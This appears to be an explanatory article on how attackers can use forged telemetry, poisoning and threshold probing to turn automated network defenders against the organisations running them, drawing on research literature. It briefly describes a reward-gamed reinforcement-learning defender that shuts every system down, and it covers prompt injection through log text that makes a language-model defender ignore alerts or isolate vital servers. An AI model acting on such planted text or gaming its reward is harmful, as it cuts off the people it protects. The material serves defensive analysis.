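# Turning automated network defenders against their owners: forged inputs and automated probing

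## Automated network defenders and the two ways to exploit them

An automated defender is software that detects suspected attacks on a computer network and acts against them without a person approving each action. It may block an address, cut a machine off from the network, disable a user's account or change a setting. Organisations use such software because an intruder can do serious damage in the time an analyst takes to read an alert. But an attacker who can influence what the software reads, or watch how it reacts, may be able to turn it against the organisation that runs it.

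A small accident from June 2020 shows the mechanism. grinnZli (2020), in *MSR3012 attack-defense policy DNS trouble*, asked for help on a user forum of the manufacturer HPE because a router had begun to block its own name servers. Name servers are part of the Domain Name System (DNS) and translate website names into numerical addresses. Without them, most of the internet is unreachable in practice, even though the connection itself still works. The router had a rule against port scans, in which somebody quickly tries many of a machine's numbered entry points to see which are open. It had counted six scans and blacklisted four addresses, including the Google and Yandex name servers it used for lookups. When grinnZli printed the list, the router had dropped more than 700 packets from those two servers, and the block had about eight minutes left.

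The thread contains no evidence of an attacker. This was a false positive, meaning that a defender judged harmless activity to be an attack. Name servers are prone to triggering false positives because they send many short replies. pjang, a staff member at the firewall maker Fortinet, describes the same problem with a rule against floods. The rule counts the packets per second that arrive at one address, whether or not they answer a request from inside the company. Most companies' computers share one or a few public addresses, so the replies to everyone's lookups and video calls arrive there. pjang warns that at the default limit of 2,000 packets per second, switching on blocking will almost certainly disrupt users.

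grinnZli's remedy was an allowlist, a list of addresses that the defender may not act against. It covered the four blocked servers and nothing else, and three days later the scan rule was blocking other addresses.

An attacker could produce the same outage on purpose. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) describes how anyone who can send packets with a false return address can make an attack appear to come from a network's name servers. A defender that blocks the apparent source will then cut those servers off, so a few forged packets can lead it to deny service to its own network.

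### From sensing to acting

Automated defenders vary widely in design, but they all run some version of the same loop. They sense the network by collecting telemetry, which consists of the logs, alerts, traffic records and measurements that describe network activity. They judge whether that telemetry indicates an attack, then act. The action changes the network, which produces new telemetry.

Ptacek and Newsham used an early standard model with a component for each step (event generators, analysis engines and countermeasures) and a fourth for storage. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) drew up a more elaborate design for NATO in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*. Their agent identifies the state of its surroundings, plans, selects and carries out an action, and monitors the effects so that it can adjust. It also learns and can negotiate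 with other agents.

In grinnZli's router the loop was much simpler. The router sensed packets arriving from Google's server, classified the pattern as a scan, and blacklisted the source. The classification depended on a threshold, the level of suspicion, count or rate at which a defender acts. No step in the loop checked what the address was for or what would stop working without it. Outsiders also supply part of the data collected in the sensing step, because anyone who sends a packet to a network or tries to log in to it adds to the telemetry.

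Several kinds of system run this loop today. Intrusion prevention systems monitor network traffic or a single computer and intervene when they detect an attack. The usual reference is the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) from NIST, the US standards institute. Endpoint protection runs on individual laptops and servers, where it can stop programs and refuse connections. Log correlation with scripted response gathers records from across an organisation and runs a prepared script when a combination of them suggests an intrusion. It usually runs in the security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that monitor an organisation for attacks and respond to them.

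The two newer kinds depend on machine learning. A reinforcement-learning defender has learned its policy by trial and error, usually in a simulated network, where a program scores the results of its actions and adjusts the defender's behaviour towards higher scores. The scoring is hard to get right. A joint report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute gives the example of a defender rewarded only for keeping malware off every system, which could succeed by turning every system off. A language-model defender uses a large language model to read telemetry as text and recommend or take action.

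Products mix these categories. Microsoft, for example, lists decision trees, neural networks and small language models among the detectors behind its automatic attack disruption service, which contains intrusions in progress. Organisations differ in how much they let these systems do without human involvement.

### Containment actions and their costs

A containment action is a defensive step that cuts something off. There are only a few common ones, and each does harm when applied to the wrong target.

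| Containment action | Cost when the target is wrong |
|---|---|
| End a connection | One user or program loses a session. The damage spreads only if other systems depend on that link. |
| Block an address | Everything at that address becomes unreachable. If it belongs to a name server, staff lose most websites and online services. |
| Isolate a machine | Its user stops work. If the machine is a server, so does everybody who relies on it. |
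| Disable an account | One person cannot log in. If that person is an administrator, the organisation may lose the means to undo the mistake. |
| Change a setting, such as a firewall rule | Legitimate traffic fails, often with no obvious cause, until somebody finds the change. |
| Stop a service or wipe a computer | Users lose the service, or any data without a backup. |

Makers of these products try to limit the harm. When Microsoft isolates a device automatically, the device keeps its link to the security services, the isolation expires after a time, and staff can lift it sooner. Customers can also exempt particular machines and accounts, although Microsoft advises against this because the defence will not act on them.

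A defender's mistakes can do far more harm when the network controls a moving machine. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues (2024) trained defenders for a simulated convoy of military trucks, in which software drives the vehicles behind the leader. They warn that filtering out engine-control messages as a security measure would be a denial of service, which is dangerous in a moving vehicle. They add that an emergency-brake signal is always an anomaly but may be genuine, so a defender that blocks messages because they are rare would suppress it when it is most needed. In one of their attack scenarios, a false fire alarm is sent to delay the convoy. The possible defences include blocking that one alarm, blocking all alarms and cutting power to the source. Blocking all alarms would stop the attack but leave the crew without warning of a real fire.

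A less obvious problem is that automated responses can confuse an organisation's own analysts. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fraudulent site. Within minutes, Microsoft's Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices, as designed. The organisation's analysts did not realise that their own software had imposed the restrictions. They thought an intruder was spreading through the network and escalated to the security leadership.

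### Forged input

Forged input is telemetry that an attacker has fabricated or provoked to make the defender misjudge what is happening and act against something the organisation needs. The four main ways to do this require very different things of the attacker.

Spoofing means making traffic or a message appear to come from someone else. It is easiest with protocols that don't set up a connection first, because the attacker can send forged packets without needing to see a reply. Protocols that begin with a handshake, an exchange in which each side must answer the other, are harder to spoof from a distance. Ptacek and Newsham noted that this protection disappears if the defender does not check that the handshake took place.

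The damage depends on how the defender responds. One that only closes suspicious connections can break a few sessions, but one that rewrites router filters can cut off whole sites. Network Computing, a trade magazine, once described a hypothetical attacker who forges packets from every address owned by AOL, then a huge internet provider, so that a company's defender blocks all of AOL's customers. An older article published by the security firm Symantec describes another aim, which is to knock the network offline so often that the administrator turns off automatic response.

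In staged activity, the attacker really does scan a server or misuse an account, without using a false address, to trigger the automated response. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described a version of Symantec's protection software that responded to heavy scanning of its own management server by blocking all further traffic to it. The telemetry was accurate, but the block is what an attacker would want.

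CSO Online reports an experiment by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training body. Enriquez built a test network with 18 accounts and imitated a human intruder working through several of them until Defender identified an attack with high confidence. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could get into the domain. An attacker would need some control of accounts inside the network to do the same, which makes this much harder than spoofing. An intruder who is already inside would probably use it to gain time, because the people who would respond could not log in. Microsoft declined to comment on Enriquez's paper and said that customers can exclude users and devices and reverse automated actions.

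Text planted in logs is mainly a threat to defenders built on language models. Many log entries copy words that an outsider chose. A conventional program treats those words as data, but a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it examines as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting text where the model will later read it and follow it as an instruction. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never converses with the model. The planted text might tell the model to disregard an alert, which would help an intruder hide, or it might present a vital server as the source of an attack and call for its isolation. A person may catch the error if the model can only make recommendations, but if the model controls the firewall, an attacker can use a log entry to choose who gets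 cut off.

Poisoning works earlier, by corrupting the data from which a defender learns its model, signatures or rules. For example, a defender might generate signatures, the patterns it uses to recognise attacks, from samples of suspicious traffic. If an attacker inserts a common, harmless phrase into those samples, the resulting signature may match ordinary business traffic, and the defender will then block its own users without further action by the attacker. Outsiders cannot use live traffic to corrupt the training of a reinforcement-learning defender trained in a simulator, so an attacker would have to reach it during development, a risk that CSET and the Turing Institute raise. Poisoning is slower than the other methods and gives the attacker less control over when it takes effect, but its effects can outlast the attacker's presence.

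### Probing

Probing means sending test activity and watching the reaction to infer how a defender decides. The attacker hopes to learn the defender's operating rules, which are its unpublished thresholds, exemptions, waiting periods, limits and conditions for calling a person. Even a simple block has several such settings. *DNS DDoS Mitigations for Continued Service*, a configuration guide from the network equipment maker F5, has separate settings for how long an attack must last before its source is blocked and how long the source stays blocked.

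A defender that acts cannot fully hide how it works, because its actions have visible effects. If traffic passes at one rate and stops at a slightly higher one, the threshold lies between them. The time until access returns shows how long the block lasts. A source that never gets blocked may be on an allowlist. A response within a second suggests software, while one that takes twenty minutes suggests that a person looked first. Error messages can reveal more than the block itself if they state which rule applied. *Symantec Endpoint Protection ReadyNAS Port Scan* (steveoelliott, 2016) quotes a notice from endpoint software that had mistaken a file server for a port scanner. The notice named the offence, the ports involved, the blocked address and the duration, 600 seconds. It appeared on the protected computer, where it helps the owner diagnose the fault, but an intruder with access to that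 computer could also read it.

Ptacek and Newsham systematically tested four commercial detectors as black boxes. They sent each one a series of subtly different packet sequences and worked out from its alarms how it processed traffic. Once they had written the scripts, they could test a new product in minutes. But they could read the detector's own console, while an outsider normally sees only whether the traffic still gets through. A missing reply might mean a block, a lost packet or a busy server. Each probe also risks attracting attention, and the owner may change the rules during the testing.

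Some attackers will not need to probe. The default threshold in pjang's article is public, and grinnZli posted most of a router's defensive configuration to an open forum while asking for help.

### How the attacks combine, and how they differ from evasion

An attacker who forges input without knowing the defender's rules is guessing. Suppose that a company's defender only sends an email when it detects a flood but blocks the source for ten minutes when it detects a scan. An attacker who forges a flood from the company's name server only warns the staff. An attacker who has learned the rules will forge a scan instead, and repeat it every ten minutes to make the outage continuous. Probing can also show which servers are exempt and how large a response has to be before the defender calls a person. An attacker does not need to probe first if the product runs on its default settings or if almost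 any alarm leads to a block.

Both attacks differ from evasion, which means getting a defender to miss a real attack. Most of Ptacek and Newsham's paper concerns evasion. They found, for example, that an attacker could send packets that the detector accepted but the target computer discarded, which left the detector with a meaningless jumble while the target received the attack intact. A forger instead wants the defender to raise an alarm. The difference matters when buying or tuning a defender, because the obvious remedy for evasion, a more sensitive detector, tends to make forged alarms easier to raise. Probing serves either purpose, since an attacker who finds the alarm threshold can fake enough activity to cross it or keep a real attack below it.

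The categories sometimes overlap, because an attacker can use forged input to evade a defender. A router can hold only a limited number of filter entries, and Ptacek and Newsham observed that an attacker could use them all up with fake attacks, leaving the defender unable to block a real one.

### Kinds of evidence

Reasoning from how a system works can show that an attack is possible under stated assumptions. For example, we can see without an experiment that blocking by source address is unsafe when anyone can forge the address. But reasoning can't show how many working networks meet the assumptions. Laboratory experiments measure the effect of an attack or a protection and let researchers change one thing at a time, but their networks are small and tidy, and the simulated ones leave out much of what real staff and software do. A demonstration against a product in use shows that actual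 software behaves this way. Enriquez's 18 accounts are good evidence about Defender as he configured it, but weak evidence about a large company that has exempted its administrators.

Incidents show what has happened outside the laboratory, but the intent behind them is hard to establish. The blocking of name servers in 2020 proves that a defender can cut off something its owner needs, but not whether attackers try to cause this. Probing is even harder to find in the record because it looks like the scanning that constantly reaches every public address, so a shortage of reported cases is poor evidence that nobody does it. Interviews and surveys can establish how much authority organisations give their defenders and what specialists worry about, but not whether a given attack would work.

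## What can be shown by reasoning: forged alerts and the cost of probing

Ptacek and Newsham warned briefly in their 1998 paper that forged packets can make a defender block its own name servers. They based this warning on logic alone, and their experiments measured how detectors process packets.

The attack requires an input that the attacker can forge, a defender that acts on it automatically, and a valuable target that the action can affect. If any one of these is missing, most of the harm disappears.

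Ptacek and Newsham conclude that some kinds of attack, such as ping floods, may never justify an automatic response, because anyone can forge them without seeing any replies. Checking for a completed handshake helps only if the defender tracks handshakes without mistakes, since an attacker can also exploit tracking errors.

The automatic action matters because a forged alert that goes to a person wastes only that person's time. The target also matters, because an organisation can usually do without any one connection or address. Exceptions include the sessions routers use to exchange routes to the rest of the internet.

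An owner can check these conditions for a particular product by studying its configuration, but this does not show whether automatic blocking is worth having. A defender that stops many intrusions may be worth using even if it sometimes cuts off the wrong machine. Deciding requires estimates of how likely each outcome is and how much harm it would prevent or cause.

### When a block is worth the risk

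Suppose that an alert arrives, and let p be the probability that it reports a real attack. If the defender blocks and the attack is real, the organisation gains B, the benefit of stopping it. If the activity was harmless, the organisation loses C, the cost of a wrong block. On average, blocking gains pB − (1 − p)C, compared with zero for doing nothing. That average is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

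Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In computer security, Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, distinguish the damage done by an undetected attack from the cost of acting on an alarm, which correspond roughly to B and C. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, combined such costs with a detector's error rates to find the setting at which its owner should run it.

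Many defenders make no such calculation. In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg and Johnson call a policy a "tripwire" if it switches on a defence as soon as the detector reports a matching event. They compare it to rules in existing products, such as one that blocks a host after a port scan. Whoever writes such a rule has decided in advance that p is high enough to act.

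That is easy to get wrong, because p depends on how common attacks are as well as on how accurate the detector is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. If one event in a thousand is an attack, only about 9% of the alerts are real, because harmless events are so much more common. An owner told that the detector is 99% accurate might expect nearly every block to be right, when about 91% would be wrong.

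Suppose B = 80 and C = 20, in any unit. The defender should act when p is above 20 / (80 + 20), or 0.2. If it receives 100 alerts, 30 real and 70 false, then p is 0.3, so blocking is the right policy, and acting on every alert gains 1,000. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds 100 forged alerts.

| Alerts received | Result of acting on them |
|---|---|
| 30 real and 70 false | 30 × 80 − 70 × 20 = 1,000 |
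| The same, plus 100 forged alerts naming ordinary machines | 1,000 − 100 × 20 = −1,000 |
| The same, plus 100 forged alerts naming servers whose loss costs 500 each | 1,000 − 100 × 500 = −49,000 |
| As in the row above, but with a cap of two automatic blocks on such servers | 1,000 − 2 × 500 = 0 |

In every row, the detector catches the same 30 attacks and raises the same 70 false alarms from harmless activity. Only the number of forged alerts and the machines they name change, and the attacker chooses both. In normal use, an owner can treat p and C as properties of the network, because false alarms are unintended and fall on whichever machines trigger them. During an attack, the attacker controls p and C, so a false positive rate measured in normal use doesn't predict how the defender will perform then.

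Fifty forged alerts that name ordinary machines are enough to cancel the whole gain, or only two if they name vital servers.

The defender might notice that p has fallen to 0.15 and stop blocking. That avoids the loss but gives up the original gain of 1,000 and lets 30 real attacks go ahead. An attacker who wants automatic response switched off, as in the older Symantec article, would be content with either outcome.

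### Protecting the expensive targets

The defender could do better by applying the formula to each target separately. For a vital server with C = 500 and B still 80, it should block only when p exceeds 500 / 580, or about 0.86, so weak evidence would no longer be enough to cut the server off.

However, B may also be larger for the same server. If it holds every password in the organisation, stopping a real intruder there might be worth 2,000, and the threshold drops back to 0.2. A machine's importance is a reason both to be cautious about disconnecting it and to respond quickly when somebody breaks into it. Using the formula to choose between them requires a good estimate of p, and forged alerts distort that estimate.

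A cap avoids the problem because it works for any value of p. It limits the loss from wrong blocks to 1,000, or two blocks at 500 each, even if an attacker forges a thousand alerts. But the zero in the table makes the cap look better than it is. It leaves out the time somebody must spend reading the 98 alerts on which the defender took no action, which is more than eight hours at five minutes each. It is also correct only if none of the 30 real attacks involves a vital server. An attacker who knows about the cap could use it up with two forged alerts and then attack a third server without triggering an automatic response. Only experiments can show how much protection caps and allowlists give in practice.

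### Why good policies tend to have thresholds

The formula gives a threshold for a single alert, whereas real defenders watch a stream of telemetry and choose among several actions. Optimal stopping theory, the study of when to act while watching an uncertain process, suggests that even a more sophisticated policy would still need thresholds and so would be no harder to predict.

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, modelled an organisation with a public gateway that both customers and attackers can use. At each time step, there is a 1% chance that an intrusion begins. The defender can't see the intrusion, so it uses counts of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts to update its belief, the probability that an intrusion is under way. It has a limited number of actions and must take them in a fixed order: revoke users' certificates, block the addresses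 that the detector has flagged, and finally close the gateway to everyone. The scoring rewards each step of normal service and penalises each step of intrusion.

Hammar and Stadler proved that if the defender has one action, some optimal policy takes it exactly when the belief reaches a fixed threshold. If the defender has several, some optimal policy has one threshold for each number of actions left. This second result requires, roughly, that higher counts in the telemetry always be stronger evidence of an intrusion. The thresholds never fall as the defender uses up its actions, so a moderate suspicion may justify revoking certificates, while closing the gateway later requires at least as much confidence and usually more.

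The thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) restates the theorem, and *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) derives a policy with the same threshold structure for a defender that keeps changing its system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

These theorems show that a defender loses nothing by using a threshold policy when the model fits, though they do not rule out good policies without a threshold. Threshold policies are also simple to write down and quick to learn, so designers have good reason to choose them, and an attacker can reasonably guess that they did.

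In the 2021 model, the attacker starts at a random moment and then follows a script. Nobody forges alerts, and the defender learns what an intrusion looks like from recordings made with and without attacks. An attacker who forges alerts can exploit what the defender has learned. Suppose the defender initially puts the probability of an intrusion at 1%, and a burst of alerts is ten times as likely during an intrusion as at other times. One burst raises that probability to about 9%, a second to 50% and a third to 91%. An attacker who can provoke three bursts without breaking in can therefore trigger almost any response the defender has.

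Forged bursts of alerts would probably work best if they imitated a novice attacker. In Hammar and Stadler's test network, the alert counts during a novice's attack stood out clearly from normal traffic, while those during more skilled attackers' attacks mostly overlapped with it. The novice used noisy scans and password guessing, so the telemetry that changes the defender's belief most is also the easiest to produce on purpose.

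### Finding a fixed threshold

An attacker can find an exact threshold by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Suppose a defender blocks any source that exceeds a certain number of requests per minute, somewhere from 1 to 1,000. The attacker first tries 500 requests per minute. If the defender blocks that, the threshold is in the lower half, and the attacker tries 250 next. If not, the attacker tries 750. Ten tries are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

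This calculation assumes that the threshold stays fixed during the search, that more activity never makes a block less likely, and that the attacker can tell a block from a lost packet and can continue after being blocked. If each block lasts ten minutes, an attacker with one address could spend up to 100 minutes waiting, while an attacker with ten addresses would not need to wait.

The owner's staff might notice the probing. If each of ten probes independently has a 5% chance of being noticed, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An intruder who has spent months getting into a network might not accept a 40% risk of being noticed, but someone using hijacked computers on the other side of the world has little to fear from it.

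### Adding randomness

The defender can make its threshold harder to find by responding at random to requests near it. If it blocks only some requests at a given level, one probe reveals little, and the attacker has to repeat it to estimate how often the defender blocks.

By Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in statistics, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent trials are enough to estimate a rate to within ε with a probability of error no greater than δ. That is about 185 trials for an estimate within 0.1 at 95% confidence. Repeating this at each of the ten levels in the search takes 1,850 probes. If each probe has a 5% risk of being noticed, the chance that even the first 185 all go unnoticed is about 1 in 13,000.

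Randomising is probably a weaker defence than these figures imply, because 1,850 is the number of probes needed by one rather clumsy method. The attacker only has to find where the response rate crosses some value, such as 50%, and can do that without measuring the rate accurately at every level. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies this problem in general form. Its method estimates where the crossing might be, probes at the most informative point, and updates the estimate after each answer. For 1,000 levels and a margin of 0.1 around a 50% response rate, the main term of the paper's formula comes to about 343 probes, although smaller terms add to it.

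Gretta and Price also proved a lower bound on the number of probes an attacker needs. The worst case for the attacker is a defender that responds 40% of the time at every level below the threshold and 60% of the time at every level above it. Against this defender, any method that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least about 290 probes on average. Strong randomisation can therefore multiply the number of probes by about thirty, and no search method can avoid that increase entirely.

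However, a defender that follows the 40/60 rule ignores 40% of the events it should act on. In the earlier example, acting on 60% of the alerts would gain 600 instead of 1,000. The defender would also respond to 40% of the activity below the threshold, most of which is presumably harmless, and each wrong block would subtract another 20 from the gain.

A defender loses less by randomizing its responses only in a narrow band around the threshold. Hammar and Stadler's trained policies have such a band because the learning method required a smooth curve instead of a sharp step. With the threshold at a belief of 0.5, their formula gives a 2% chance of acting at 0.45 and a 98% chance at 0.55. Outside the band, the defender's responses are as reliable as they would be without randomness, so an attacker can find its edges quickly. Few attackers need to locate the threshold more precisely than that,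 because they can go well above the band to trigger a block or stay well below it to avoid one.

Randomness also gives an attacker a reason to keep trying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a randomised classifier that is right with probability p is right N times in a row with probability p to the power N. Under the 40/60 rule, an attack above the threshold has a 92% chance of getting past at least once in five attempts. A forger who sends five events below the threshold has the same 92% chance of provoking at least one wrong block.

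Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the effect on image classifiers. They fixed the random choices in one defence, so that the same picture always received the same classification, and compared it with the original. The randomised version did worse as the number of attempts rose. But fixing the randomness can reduce accuracy. Against another kind of attack, a fully fixed version of a different defence classified 67% of the images correctly, compared with 88% for the random original. Alternating between two noise patterns recovered most of the difference.

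A network defender could use the same idea by picking a secret random threshold for each source address and keeping it for a day. Repeating a probe from the same address that day would then reveal nothing new. An attacker with many addresses would still face a new random threshold at each one.

### How likely are the staff to notice?

Much of the case for randomising depends on the 5% chance of noticing each probe, which is illustrative rather than measured. A probe may be a few failed logins or a short run of page requests, which look like ordinary traffic on a busy network. The next table shows how much the result changes if the chance is one in a thousand.

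| Number of probes | Chance that all go unnoticed at 5% risk each | At 0.1% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99% |
| 343 | About 1 in 44 million | 71% |
| 1,850 | Practically zero | 16% |

The figures also assume that each probe's chance of being noticed is independent of the others. An analyst who spots one probe will probably look for more, which makes a long search riskier for the attacker than the table suggests. But a team that has learned to ignore scans will ignore all of them, which makes a long search less risky.

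An attacker who probes from many identities loses less with each discovery. At a 5% risk of discovery per probe, 1,850 probes would lead to about 93 discoveries. If the attacker loses only one hijacked address each time, it may accept those losses. The defender does better if it can link the addresses by their timing or behaviour and treat the whole series as one event.

The attacker can avoid the risk by testing a copy of the product offline, as Ptacek and Newsham did with commercial detectors on their own test network. This shows the default settings, how the software counts events and how its notices are worded, but not the thresholds that a particular owner has changed or the machines on the allowlist. Offline testing can still make the search for those much shorter. If the product offers only five settings for a threshold, three answers from the live network are enough to identify the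 owner's choice.

### Rules with many inputs

A threshold on one number is the easiest case. Many detectors combine hundreds or thousands of features, and an attacker might not know which matter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries it takes to defeat such a classifier. Their attacker starts with one example that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can submit variations and see the verdicts. The attacker wants a version of the desired message that gets through and loses as little of its usefulness as possible. Finding one can be much easier than learning the classifier's whole rule.

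Lowd and Meek concentrated on linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight, add up the weights and flag anything whose total exceeds a threshold. When the features are numbers, the attacker can turn a flagged example into a harmless one by changing one feature at a time. The change that flips the verdict identifies a feature that matters. The attacker then adjusts that feature until the example sits almost on the boundary, and varies each of the others to see how far it must move before the verdict flips again. From those distances, the attacker can work out the relative weights. Each measurement is a binary search, so the total number of queries stays manageable even with many features.

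Features that are simply present or absent, such as words in an email, are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for every case. Even so, they found a procedure guaranteed to disguise a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the message that passes, undoes any change that isn't needed to pass, and replaces pairs of changes with single ones until neither step is possible.

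They tried an improved version on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker could add or remove words from a list. With a list of 1,000 random words, the median attack took 23,000 queries on one filter and 9,000 on the other. With a 23,000-word dictionary, it took 261,000 and 119,000 queries, respectively. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a single word that changed the verdict, which made up 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other.

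These numbers are far larger than ten. A spammer with a test account can easily send it a hundred thousand messages, but a hundred thousand probes against a defender that blocks addresses would be slow and conspicuous. Lowd and Meek chose their procedures for ease of analysis, and note that knowledge of the subject can reduce the number of queries considerably. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended the theory to a broader family of classifiers and again found that an attacker can evade detection by changing the attack little more than necessary, without reconstructing the whole boundary.

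All of this work concerns evasion, but the results for linear classifiers also apply to forged alerts, because swapping the labels "malicious" and "harmless" turns one linear classifier into another. An attacker can therefore use the same procedures to search for the smallest change that makes harmless activity look like an attack.

### Can a defender's rules stay secret?

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) gives the most general argument against relying on secrecy. A defender that uses machine learning learns its rule from examples. If the defender could do this, so can an attacker who collects examples of the defender's verdicts and applies the same method. The attacker's task may even be easier, because the verdicts follow a rule that the method can learn, while the original data may not.

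The result guarantees a close match only on average over typical traffic, not on rare cases. An exemption for one backup server might never appear in the attacker's sample, even though it is the detail the attacker most wants. A defender's verdicts on other people's traffic are also hard to see from outside.

Vorobeychik and Li also examined a defender that switches at random between two classifiers. The error rate of the attacker's best copy is then the rate at which the two classifiers disagree, multiplied by the probability of using the one that is used less often. If they disagree on 10% of traffic and have error rates of 4% and 8%, using each half the time gives the attacker an error rate of 5% but raises the defender's from 4% to 6%. In their basic model, the defender should almost always either use both classifiers equally or use only the better one, depending on how much it values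 concealment. In their experiments on email, the benefit of switching faded when the defender had plenty of training data, because two well-trained classifiers rarely disagree.

Operating rules are still worth keeping private. Doing so takes almost no effort, and an attacker who doesn't know the rules has to guess or probe, which leaves traces that a watchful team might find. Probing can also delay the attacker substantially when the rule is complicated, as Lowd and Meek's query counts show. An allowlist deserves particular care because it identifies the machines whose loss would most harm the organisation and the sources from which an attack would meet no automatic response.

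But a threshold is a poor secret to rely on. Cipher designers assume that an opponent knows everything about the method except the key, and a good key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all. A threshold with 1,000 possible values has far fewer to try. The defender also reveals something about the threshold each time it acts, whereas a well-designed cipher reveals nothing useful about its key in normal use. An owner can immediately replace a stolen key with one that is just as good, but may have no equally good substitute for a threshold that suits the network's traffic. Too much secrecy can also hurt the owner's staff, as when analysts mistook Microsoft's automatic restrictions for the work of an intruder.

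The alternative is to design the defender as if attackers already knew its rules. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, did this by turning their earlier model into a game. The attacker sees everything the defender sees, as well as the defender's past actions, and chooses when to begin and end the intrusion. The defender looks for the policy that does best against the worst such opponent. Each side's best response to the other again uses thresholds. The game always has an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy, but it may require the players to act at random. Randomness is useful even when the rules are public, because an attacker who knows the probability of each action still can't be sure which one the defender will take next.

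The game does not include forged alerts, so it offers no direct protection against them, but the same reasoning applies. An owner can assume that an attacker has read the whole configuration and ask how much damage that attacker could do in an hour. In the worked example, the answer is 50,000 without a cap and 1,000 with one, whatever the attacker knows. Secrecy can make the worst case less likely, but only a limit on the defender's actions reduces the damage in that case. An owner can use both, and has little reason to publish the cap's exact size, since an attacker could use it to work out how many forged alerts would exhaust the cap.

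## Laboratory experiments on rule-based and signature-based defences

Between 2006 and 2021, several research groups tested forged input and probing on defenders that match fixed rules or patterns. Most of the attacks worked, often with very little equipment. But the groups used research prototypes, recorded traffic and software that has since changed, so their success rates don't predict how well the attacks would work on current products.

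### Signature generators that block ordinary requests

In the early 2000s, self-copying programs called worms spread across the internet faster than analysts could write signatures for them. Researchers responded with automatic signature generators. These collect suspicious traffic, find strings of bytes that the samples share, and have the network's outer defences drop any traffic containing those strings.

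In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) turned an automatic signature generator against the network it was protecting. Their "allergy attack" is a form of poisoning that leads the generator to produce a signature that matches legitimate traffic.

One experiment tested a prototype called Autograph, which treats an address as a scanner once it has made more than a set number of failed connections. Autograph then stores whatever that address sends over successful connections, cuts the stored traffic into blocks, and turns the most common blocks into signatures. The attack machines therefore had to behave briefly like scanners and then send the web request that the attacker wanted blocked. Autograph classified the request as worm traffic based on which machines sent it, regardless of its content.

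As safeguards, Autograph ignored blocks that came from too few sources and kept a list of harmless blocks, checked by hand during a training period, that could never become signatures. Chung and Mok made their task harder by adding every block of the target requests and of five related requests to that list. They then sent random fragments of each request instead of the whole. Autograph cut the fragments in different places from the whole requests, so some of the new blocks straddled two listed blocks and matched neither.

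The attacker in this experiment did not see Autograph's reactions or know its settings. Two machines each made 1,500 connections per round, sending each of 30 fragments 50 times. Chung and Mok targeted three pages on a University of Texas website and ran ten rounds for each combination of settings. When the fragments were at least as long as Autograph's minimum block, at least eight rounds in ten produced a signature that would have blocked the page.

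Many of the signatures even matched every web request from Internet Explorer, the browser that had generated the test requests. Users of other browsers would mostly have noticed nothing, which would have made the fault harder to diagnose.

The experiment's main weakness is that Autograph received only attack traffic, without the scans and small outbreaks that reach any real network. Chung and Mok estimated that 20 machines sending each fragment 200 times would stand out from that background, but they did not test this.

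One protection is to compare each new signature with stored normal traffic before using it. Chung and Mok thought this too slow. Polygraph, another signature generator, had needed up to ten minutes to process a fairly small set of samples with five days of web traffic stored, a long time during a worm outbreak.

A faster computer would solve that problem, but the store would still contain only past traffic, which is their other objection. Many websites build page addresses from dates or serial numbers, so an attacker can predict the address of next month's security bulletin and cause the defence to generate a signature for it now. The signature passes the false-positive check because it matches nothing in the store, and it then blocks the bulletin on the day it appears. The 2006 paper describes this version of the attack but does not test it.

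Chung and Mok also analysed eight other signature generators without testing them. One compared suspicious packets across several organisations and wrote a signature only when more than one had seen the same packet. An attacker can meet this requirement by sending the same packet to all the organisations.

Vigilante, the system they judged safe, replayed each attack in an isolated environment, traced how the input had taken control of the program, and blocked only inputs that would do the same. An ordinary web request doesn't take control of the program, so Vigilante wouldn't block it however often an attacker sent it. However, somebody has to run and monitor a copy of the vulnerable software, which is more work than watching traffic at the edge of the network.

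### Decoys in the training samples

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) simulated a worm that sends decoys along with its real attacks. The decoys were mainly meant to help the worm evade detection, since a generator that learns from them may never produce a signature that catches the worm. But some of the resulting signatures would also have blocked a large share of legitimate traffic.

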